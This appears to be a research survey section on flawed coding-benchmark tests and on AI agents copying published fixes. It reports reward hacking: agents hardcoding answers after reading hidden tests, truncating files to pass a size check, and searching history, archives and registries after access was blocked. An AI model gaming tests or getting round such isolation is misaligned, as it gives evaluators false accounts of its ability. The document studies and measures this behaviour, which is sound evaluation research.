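Training data from R2E-Gym, which uses real software changes instead of planted bugs, gave a similar result. Of 485 patches with usable probes, 81 (16.7%) differed on a case from the bug report, and the first reviewer judged 26 (5.4%) to be wrong. Rajan does not claim that these examples made the trained models worse, and Zhang's experiment with weak tests, described earlier, found little damage.

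### Tests written to repair the tasks

Rajan selected 11 tasks with weak tests and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write additional tests that would fail on the attacker's patches. Each new test first had to pass on the gold patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed this check, so they would have rejected the correct fix.

Many of the faults were simple programming errors. One test expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them, and another passed the same argument twice. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 435 failing tests that two AI tools had written to reproduce bugs. The most common problems were mechanical and implementation errors, such as a wrong file path or a check on the wrong value, while misunderstanding the bug report was less common.

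The audit describes six of Rajan's faulty tests in detail. Two of them were supposed to block patches that turned out to be copies of the gold patch, but any test that blocks such a copy must also fail on the gold patch itself. The 61.9% rate is therefore probably higher than it would have been if every target had been a real hack.

Newer models write better tests, but passing on the gold patch is a low standard. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) ran model-written tests on many correct and incorrect patches for each of 619 tasks. Claude Opus 5's tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the gold patch for 68.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches on average, but they accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. They failed on the buggy code, passed on the gold patch and classified every other patch correctly for just 9.2% of the tasks, the highest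 share for any model. The labels "correct" and "incorrect" depend on the benchmarks' official tests, although Lu and colleagues tried to remove tasks where those tests were weak or too narrow.

The first version of Rajan's audit relied on an LLM judge to decide whether a new test would block a hack. With the judge alone, 10 of the 11 tasks counted as improved enough to keep. When Rajan also required the tests to pass on the gold patch, 9 still did. For the third version, Rajan ran the tests on both the gold patch and the hack they were meant to block. The judge was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it had classified a test as blocking a hack and the run gave a clear answer. Among tests that had already passed on the gold patch, it was wrong in 16 of 42 cases. Of the seven hackable tasks that the judge had rated as repaired, only one had tests that blocked all of its known hacks.

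## Stronger hidden tests, and correct patches that fail them

SWE-bench's organisers publish the patches that agents submit, so an evaluator who doubts the tests can write better ones and run them on patches that already passed. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 did this for SWE-bench or similar benchmarks, and all found wrong patches that had counted as solutions. New tests can be wrong too, like the ones in Rajan's audit that failed on the gold patch. A test that the gold patch passes may still reject other correct patches, which then look as if they were fitted to the visible tests.

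### UTBoost: comparing patches with the gold patch

In one SWE-bench task, a bug report for seaborn, a Python charting library, asks for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its x and y data. The benchmark's test removes x and y values from the same rows. An IBM agent passed it with a patch that drops missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length. The gold patch drops every row where either value is missing.

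*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added a test where a single x value is missing. The gold patch passes it, and IBM's patch stops with an error. The result would presumably be worse if one x and one y were missing from different rows. The lists would have equal lengths, so IBM's patch would raise no error and would pair some x values with the wrong y values.

To write such tests, GPT-4o reads the bug report and the existing tests, finds where new tests belong in the project, and makes 61 attempts per task. UTBoost then runs each new test on the gold patch and on the agent's patch. If the results differ, two researchers review the case by hand and decide whether the original tests were too weak. This review is the main protection against bad tests.

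Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the same benchmark. Of the patches that had passed those tasks, new tests rejected 92 of 584 (15.7%) in Verified and 170 of 599 (28.4%) in Lite. The paper's total of 345 wrong patches is higher because SWE-bench's grading software had parsed test logs incorrectly, and correcting it exposed failures that the new tests did not catch.

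The corrections changed 11 of 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on Lite. Some of these changes were tiny. For example, Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. The corrections removed seven of the Amazon agent's patches and three of devlo's, which left the two tied at 53.6%.

### SWE-ABS: writing wrong patches to find weak tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project also led by Boxi Yu, retested 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Its new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), while UTBoost's tests rejected 105.

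GPT-5 writes the tests in two stages. In the first, it reads the bug report, the gold patch and the tests that came with it, and writes more tests. It then generalizes any tests that require incidental details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program analysis finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

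The second stage resembles Rajan's attack. The model alters the gold patch to make variants that contain a subtle fault but still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each variant is relevant to the bug report and whether it behaves like the gold patch. If a wrong variant passes the new tests, the model writes another test to reject it. If an equivalent variant fails a test, the model loosens that test. GPT-5's first drafts of the tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. The rest of the first stage raised this to 198, and the second stage raised it to 251.

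All 30 agents changed position on the leaderboard. The leader, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

Yu and colleagues inspected the tasks by hand and corrected 53 whose new tests had passed both stages but still required something specific to the gold patch. If they had dropped those tasks instead, 1,683 patches (15.2%) would have been rejected. Almost a quarter of the rejections therefore come from tasks where the automatic filters had failed. The paper's "false rejection rate" of 10.6% is the share of tasks with overly strict tests (53 of 500), not the share of rejected patches that were correct.

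Even the paper's opening example is open to dispute. It is a request, in a Django bug report, to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The new test uses a password that isn't text, so 25 patches that skip the conversion fail. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably accept those patches.

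### TestJack: new tests for each passing patch

UTBoost and SWE-ABS build one set of tests per task and run it on every patch. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses tests aimed at each patch. It refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing trials (single attempts by an agent) on five benchmarks.

A GPT-5.5 agent breaks the task description into separate requirements and checks which ones the existing tests cover. It then searches the patch for code the tests never run, special treatment of tested inputs, and ordinary mistakes. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the patch and pass on the gold patch. A second agent, ignoring the gold patch, compares the test with the task description and rejects the test if it checks for something the description doesn't require. One surviving test is enough to refute the trial.

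| Benchmark | Passing trials | Refuted | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

DeepSWE accounts for 1,240 of the 1,545 refutations, so the 34.4% mostly describes one benchmark. The main results give these corrected success rates but no new ranking of models.

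They also don't separate reward hacking from overlooked requirements, and the paper has clear examples of both. In one DeepSWE task, a test checked that a compressed file was smaller than another file. One agent's code cut bytes off the end of the compressed file until it was smaller, so no program could decompress it. In another task, the agent wrote a working feature for assigning values to a slice of a list, but it failed when the list was assigned to a slice of itself.

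Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, which audits a sample of the trials and runs any tests it finds on all the other trials for the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this recovered 72.4% of the original refutations at 15.4% of the cost. It refuted 1,863 trials in total, but the full audit had refuted only 49.2% of them.

That disagreement affects how much to trust the 34.4%. The gold patch had already passed every shared test, and the second agent had approved each one. If the tests are sound, the full audit missed over 900 wrong patches and its figure is too low. If many of them check for behaviour the description doesn't specify, the full audit may have accepted similar tests and its figure may be too high. Yao and colleagues mostly blame ambiguous descriptions, which favours the second explanation.

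They also ran SWE-ABS on the same three benchmarks. It refuted 248 trials, and the full TestJack audit confirmed 50.4% of those refutations. The other trials may still be wrong, since the audit can miss faults. But Yao and colleagues argue that SWE-ABS can penalize legitimate choices because it takes its expectations from the gold patch.

### Do the rejected patches differ in size?

None of the three papers compares the size of rejected and surviving patches in its main results. The examples show no consistent difference in size. IBM's seaborn patch seems slightly longer than the gold patch, and the disputed Django patches can be the same length, since they differ only by a missing conversion.

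TestJack offers some indirect evidence. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with the same software on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and refuted almost four times as large a share of passing trials on Pro as on Verified. Gold patches are much longer on Pro, so more behaviour may go unchecked. But the two benchmarks also differ in programming languages and in how they describe tasks, and either difference could explain the gap.

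SWE-ABS lowered agents' scores by 14.6 points on Verified and 16.5 points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks. These drops are similar in points, but if fewer patches passed on one benchmark to begin with, the drop there was a larger share of its passing patches. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of patch size.

The SWE-ABS collection has about 22 passing patches per task, so an evaluator could easily compare the lengths of rejected and surviving patches for the same bug. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the 19.78% and 34.4% figures whether short patches are more likely to be wrong.

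### Tests that ask for more than the task does

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly because the original SWE-bench tests rejected correct patches. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that the tests were often too specific and sometimes had nothing to do with the bug report. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed free of these problems.

Many of the problems had survived the review. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that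 a model often failed, but those 82 tasks are still 16% of the benchmark.

One of the flawed tasks is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name. The bug report never mentions that name, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour can run. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one bug, but its tests cover three because the developers fixed all three at once.

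OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public Pro tasks are broken. In one, the instructions show a line of text starting with one space, but the hidden test expects two. Human reviewers in the audit also considered overly weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. A revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), lists 141 tasks with unstated test requirements and 34 with insufficient tests. Its developers repaired 119 of the 141, for example by adding a missing detail to the instructions, and discarded the other 22.

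When a patch fails because it lacks a name that the tests expect, the agent may have been given that name. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to a program in stages, 44.1% of the names missing from the agents' code appeared in the current specification and another 30.5% in an earlier one. The agents had overlooked or forgotten these names. An evaluator therefore has to look for each missing name in the task description and the existing code before concluding that the test is faulty.

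### How an honest patch comes to look like a hack

Suppose the developers of the payroll program had moved the holiday rules into a new function called is_public_holiday, which the hidden test file imports. The honest 60-line patch has the same rules in a function called holiday_on. It passes all 3 visible tests, but the import fails, so all 10 hidden tests fail. Its visible-hidden gap is 1.0, larger than the 0.9 that the 3-line hack had under the original hidden tests.

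The error messages would distinguish the two patches. A patch with stored answers usually runs and returns wrong values, whereas this one fails at import. Ten failures with the same import error are evidence of only one disagreement, so an evaluator should count them as one. Import errors don't clear a patch of suspicion, however, because a patch with stored answers would fail in the same way if the tests couldn't import it.

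Such tests can also distort comparisons by patch size. A short fix often edits an existing function that the tests call by name, while a long one is more likely to add new functions, whose names may not match those used in the tests. Long genuine patches could then fail more often than short ones for reasons unrelated to their quality. Matching on size would help only if the suspect patches and the comparison patches introduced new names equally often.

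Agents can make the same mistakes, so widespread failure on a test doesn't by itself show that the test is unfair. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) includes 575 specifications that agents never solved without help, although reviewers judged that each contained enough information to pass the tests.

Even a modest rate of false rejection can spoil a list of suspected hacks, because most passing patches are usually correct:

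share of rejected patches that are wrong = w × d ÷ (w × d + (1 − w) × f)

Here w is the share of passing patches that are wrong, d is the share of wrong patches that the new tests reject, and f is the share of correct patches that they reject. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked four coding agents to write checks from a specification. The agents missed violations on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected valid programs on 15% to 27%. The better end of both ranges gives d = 0.82 and f = 0.15. With these values and w = 0.2, 58% of the rejected patches would be wrong. At the worse end of both ranges, 38% would be wrong.

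### Checking the tests against the specification

Running a new test on the gold patch catches broken tests, but not a test that requires the gold patch's own function names, because the gold patch always has them. SWE-ABS also checks its tests on equivalent variants, but these probably keep most of the gold patch's names and structure. That may be why 53 tasks still needed correction by hand.

*Relic* (2026) proposes that evaluators can hide test cases but not requirements. If a specification requires support for JSON files, a hidden test can use any valid JSON file but can't require support for another format, such as YAML.

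Several projects have people or models apply a rule of this kind before any agent attempts the task. *SWE-sweep* (2026) asks whether any reasonable fix would pass the hidden tests. For each of 50 sampled bugs, at least three of four human reviewers agreed that it would, and all four agreed on 47 of them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, three models from different companies read each specification alongside the hidden tests, without seeing the gold patch, and all three must find the specification sufficient. *BOBA* acknowledges as a weakness that the writers and reviewers had both seen the tests. A reviewer who knows what a test requires may find it in a vague sentence that a newcomer would read differently.

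*SpecGuard* (2026) avoids this by having one model write an executable specification from the task description and the code, without seeing the tests, while another translates the tests into the proof language Lean. The system then checks whether the specification passes the translated tests. If it fails, Lean can prove that every program matching the specification would fail too. This result depends on the accuracy of both the specification and the translated tests, so a misread description could make a sound test look faulty.

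The other safeguard is to run each test on several correct solutions written independently. If a fraction p of valid solutions would fail an overly strict test, the chance that at least one of k such solutions exposes it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a test rejects 30% of valid solutions, one extra valid solution has a 30% chance of exposing the problem and five have an 83% chance. The solutions need to differ in design, since five copies of the same approach would reveal no more than one. Someone also has to establish, without relying on the tests being checked, that the solutions are correct.

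Wrong solutions are also useful for checking tests. *TestPrism* (2026), which evaluates tests on more than a single reference program, describes test suites that correctly failed on the original program and passed on the reference solution, but also accepted an invalid alternative.

When a test depends on an unstated name, the simplest repair is to add the name to the task description, but this can reveal part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) studies how hints taken from the reference solution change the information agents start with. Leaving the name out favours agents that already know the fix. For example, one Django task requires a parameter called edit_only, which its description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI read GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task and found that the model had recalled from Django's release notes that version 4.1 introduced the parameter.

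## Copied fixes that pass every hidden test

A model can pass every hidden test by finding and submitting the developers' own fix, known as the gold patch. The fixes for most SWE-bench tasks are public, so the gold patch is often on the web, in a newer release of the software, or in project history left in the model's workspace. An honest patch can fail a hidden test because it lacks a name that only the developers knew, but a copy of the gold patch includes any such name.

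### Why the final code can't reveal a copy

Suppose the payroll program is open source and the honest 60-line patch is the one its developers published. A model finds that patch and submits it unchanged. The copy passes all 3 visible tests and all 10 hidden ones, so its visible-hidden gap is 0. It is the same length as the gold patch, and a differential probe finds no difference between them. In a size-matched comparison, a model that copied all its fixes would look better than honest models at every patch size.

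Stronger hidden tests would not catch a copied fix, because any test that rejected the copy would also reject the gold patch. Any measurement that looks only at the code, including an LLM judge that reads only the finished program, has to give identical patches the same result, however they were produced.

Similarity to the gold patch is a partial exception. If a long patch matches the gold patch down to the comments and variable names, its author probably didn't write it independently. But short fixes often match by chance. Rajan's attacker, for example, wrote the gold patch while trying to avoid it. A model can also hide a copy by rewording it.

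The evidence therefore has to come from outside the patch. An evaluator can block access to the published fix and measure how far the score falls, or read the record of what the model did, including the files it opened, its web requests and its written reasoning. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and its own coding models, did both in 2026.

### Cursor's ordinary and isolated environments

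Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes Cursor's audit of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditing model saw the task and the full record of each attempt, but not whether the attempt had passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus 4.8 found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project history. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

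In a few cases, an agent found the hidden tests as well. One agent used them to hardcode the error message a test expected. Once an agent has read the hidden tests, they are no better than visible tests at catching a hardcoded hack.

Cursor then reran several models in an isolated environment. It removed the project history before each attempt and blocked network access except to approved package registries, which host the libraries that programs need.

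| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary | Isolated | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
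| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 also fell by less than 1 point on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell the most on that benchmark, and Jain says Cursor doesn't consider the model's ordinary score there reliable.

Isolation also changes how the models compare. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the ordinary environment and by 6.0 in the isolated one, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappears. Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same in the ordinary environment but differ by 3.6 points in the isolated one.

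The drop also seems to be larger at higher effort settings. Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 to 5.2 points on SWE-bench Multilingual at its three lower effort settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 at the two highest. Jain adds that attempts to hack became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. The post gives no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

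### What a drop in score includes

A copied fix is poor evidence that the model couldn't have written one itself. Opus 4.8 used a retrieved fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, so about 55% of all its attempts passed that way (0.63 × 87.1%), but isolation lowered its score by only 14 points. If isolation affected only those attempts, the model could have solved about three quarters of them without the retrieved fix. Anthropic reports something similar for Opus 4.6 on a web-search benchmark, where 8 of 11 answers were still correct after it removed the leaks and reran the problems.

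Copying can also be common when the drop in score is small, because the drop estimates how much copying helped. An audit of the records estimates how often it happened. Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, reviewed SWE-bench Pro runs by Opus 4.6 and classed more than 12% as cheating, according to VentureBeat. The same model lost less than 1 point in Cursor's comparison. The two set-ups may have differed, or Opus 4.6 may have copied fixes it could have written itself.

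Strict tests can add to the drop. According to the revised version of the benchmark, 141 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks have tests that require something missing from the description. A model that solved every task except these would score about 81%, so a score of 87.1% must include dozens of them. A copied fix always contains the missing detail, which a model writing its own fix can only sometimes guess. Some of the patches that failed in isolation may therefore have been correct.

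Isolation also cuts off legitimate documentation, such as manuals and the source code of libraries the project uses. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that Poolside, another developer of coding models, considered blocking the code-hosting site GitHub but did not want to discourage agents from reading other projects' code there. If a model fails in isolation because it can't check how a library works, its earlier success wasn't cheating.

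An NVIDIA experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, with and without network access. They removed later project history in every run. DeepSWE's tasks are original, so their answers are harder to find online.

| Model | Drop without network, SWE-bench Multilingual | Drop without network, DeepSWE |
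|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.4 points | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 12.7 points | 4.4 points |

If documentation is equally useful on both benchmarks, the DeepSWE column estimates the cost of losing it:

effect of lost answers ≈ drop where fixes are published − drop where they are not

By this estimate, lost answers account for 5 to 11 points, more than half of each model's drop on SWE-bench Multilingual. The estimate is crude because the two benchmarks use different projects and DeepSWE has only 113 tasks. Some DeepSWE runs also succeeded with retrieved answers, so losing documentation may lower scores by less than the table shows.

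### Sealing the environment

It is hard to isolate agents from existing fixes. After Poolside removed later project history from its tasks, its agents looked for the fix on GitHub, and after it blocked GitHub they tried web archives and package registries. Many tasks need some network access, so an evaluator can't always block everything. Cursor's isolated environment left approved registries open, and these may carry a newer release of the same software that contains the fix.

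*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its models, describes a more systematic approach. Xiaomi deleted build logs, caches and other files that could reveal a solution, then had a separate agent search for remaining leaks. The agent found many routes to leaked solutions that the developers had not seen in training. Xiaomi repeated the cleaning and the search until the agent could no longer find a leak.

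In 2026, Zheng, Shang and colleagues made SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a hardened version of SWE-bench Pro. According to Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the hardened version removes leftover history, hidden tests and revealing metadata from the environment.

### Searching where there is no answer

Gui tested whether models still look for a fix when the environment contains none. The 20 tasks come from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and don't appear in public benchmarks. Gui removed later history, blocked network access and made the files read-only, so the models could analyse the problem and plan a fix but not edit the code. Eight models from five Chinese developers attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline.

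Nearly all of the eight searched for the answer. They typically began with an honest attempt, turned to the project history when they got stuck, and sometimes went on to search the whole disk. Only two tasks involved no such searches: correcting an email address in a file header and adding a single label to a file format's description.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to fix a timing fault in Linux. It reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an old version and that the real fix might still be in the stored data. It then searched the history, the network and the disk before settling on its own plan. The model was acting on a guess about how the benchmark worked, which goes beyond checking whether someone has already fixed the bug.

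Other behaviour that Gui flags is more ambiguous. The most severe category includes listing installed libraries, which an engineer might do for ordinary reasons. The paper records which kinds of search appeared in each set of three runs but not how many of the three contained them, so it can't give a cheating rate.

Opus 4.8 almost never searched. Gui flagged it only once, on a build-system task where inspecting installed packages is part of the job. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor found that Opus 4.8 had copied most of its successful fixes. The model had web access in Cursor's audit but not in Gui's test, and the effort settings and instructions may also have differed. A model that behaves well without web access may still copy fixes when it can find them online.

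### A learned shortcut or ordinary practice?

Gui argues that models learn to search for the fix as a shortcut in training environments that leak answers. The study doesn't examine training, so its evidence is indirect, but developers' reports give better support. One of Poolside's models jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, to about 64%, over a weekend of reinforcement learning, without a matching gain on other benchmarks. The model had been finding solutions in the project history. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that many new ways of reward hacking emerged in the later stages of reinforcement learning, including attempts to reconnect the local project to its public copy.

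GRPO would produce this, since it rewards a copied fix like any other pass. Xiaomi tried to prevent it by giving zero reward to any attempt that demonstrably depended on a leaked or outside answer. Such attempts stayed below 2% of the total throughout its final training runs. But a model that searched, found nothing and then solved the problem would presumably keep its reward, so the penalty may do little to discourage searching. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash was among the models that searched in Gui's tests.

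Looking for an existing fix can also be read as ordinary professional practice. An engineer repairing an old version of a program should check whether a newer version has the fix. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to reproduce an image-rendering program and found a similar one on its author's website. They say this "cannot be dismissed as cheating outright", because relating a problem to solved ones is a key engineering skill.

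The two readings are compatible, since a model can learn a habit in training that is also reasonable when no rule forbids it. A clear rule provides a better test. Ludwig and colleagues added an instruction to write an original solution without outside help. On SWE-bench Multilingual with network access, the share of runs in which models tried to reach the project's public code fell from 30–68% to at most 0.2%. Most of the remaining violations involved recalling code from memory. The models' scores fell to about their level without network access.

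These models could evidently follow the rule, which favours the second reading for them. But the instruction also included a warning that solutions that relied on outside help would be discarded, so it may have worked partly as a threat. When Adams and colleagues told an especially hack-prone version of their model not to copy solutions, hacking decreased but did not stop.

Searching is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty unless the model was clearly told not to search, in which case it is much stronger evidence. The distinction matters less for the benchmark score. NIST points out that loopholes also make comparisons unfair because they penalize models that keep to the intended task.

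### What the record can miss

Reading the record works best when the model retrieves a fix openly. Ludwig and colleagues had three models judge each run and compared their majority verdicts with human reviews of 400 runs by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. When Qwen had network access and no rule, the reviewers and the judges agreed in 93% of cases on whether it had successfully used a shortcut. Without network access, agreement fell to 70%, partly because it was hard to tell whether Qwen was recalling a fix or working it out.

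The definitions differ most on recall. Ludwig and colleagues count a fix rebuilt from memory as a shortcut, while Gui counts it as honest work. Using Ludwig and colleagues' definition, the judges found that memory had helped in 23% to 34% of the SWE-bench Multilingual runs with no network access and no rule. Isolation can't remove this knowledge, and if a model recalls a fix without mentioning it in its reasoning, the record won't show it.

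New bugs with no published fix avoid both problems. Gui's tasks only partly meet this standard, because they were new to benchmarks but came from public projects. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg had fixed the bug and tried to download the corrected code. Jain says Cursor prefers to test on private projects for this reason. Agents tested on private projects can also keep the web access they would have in ordinary work.
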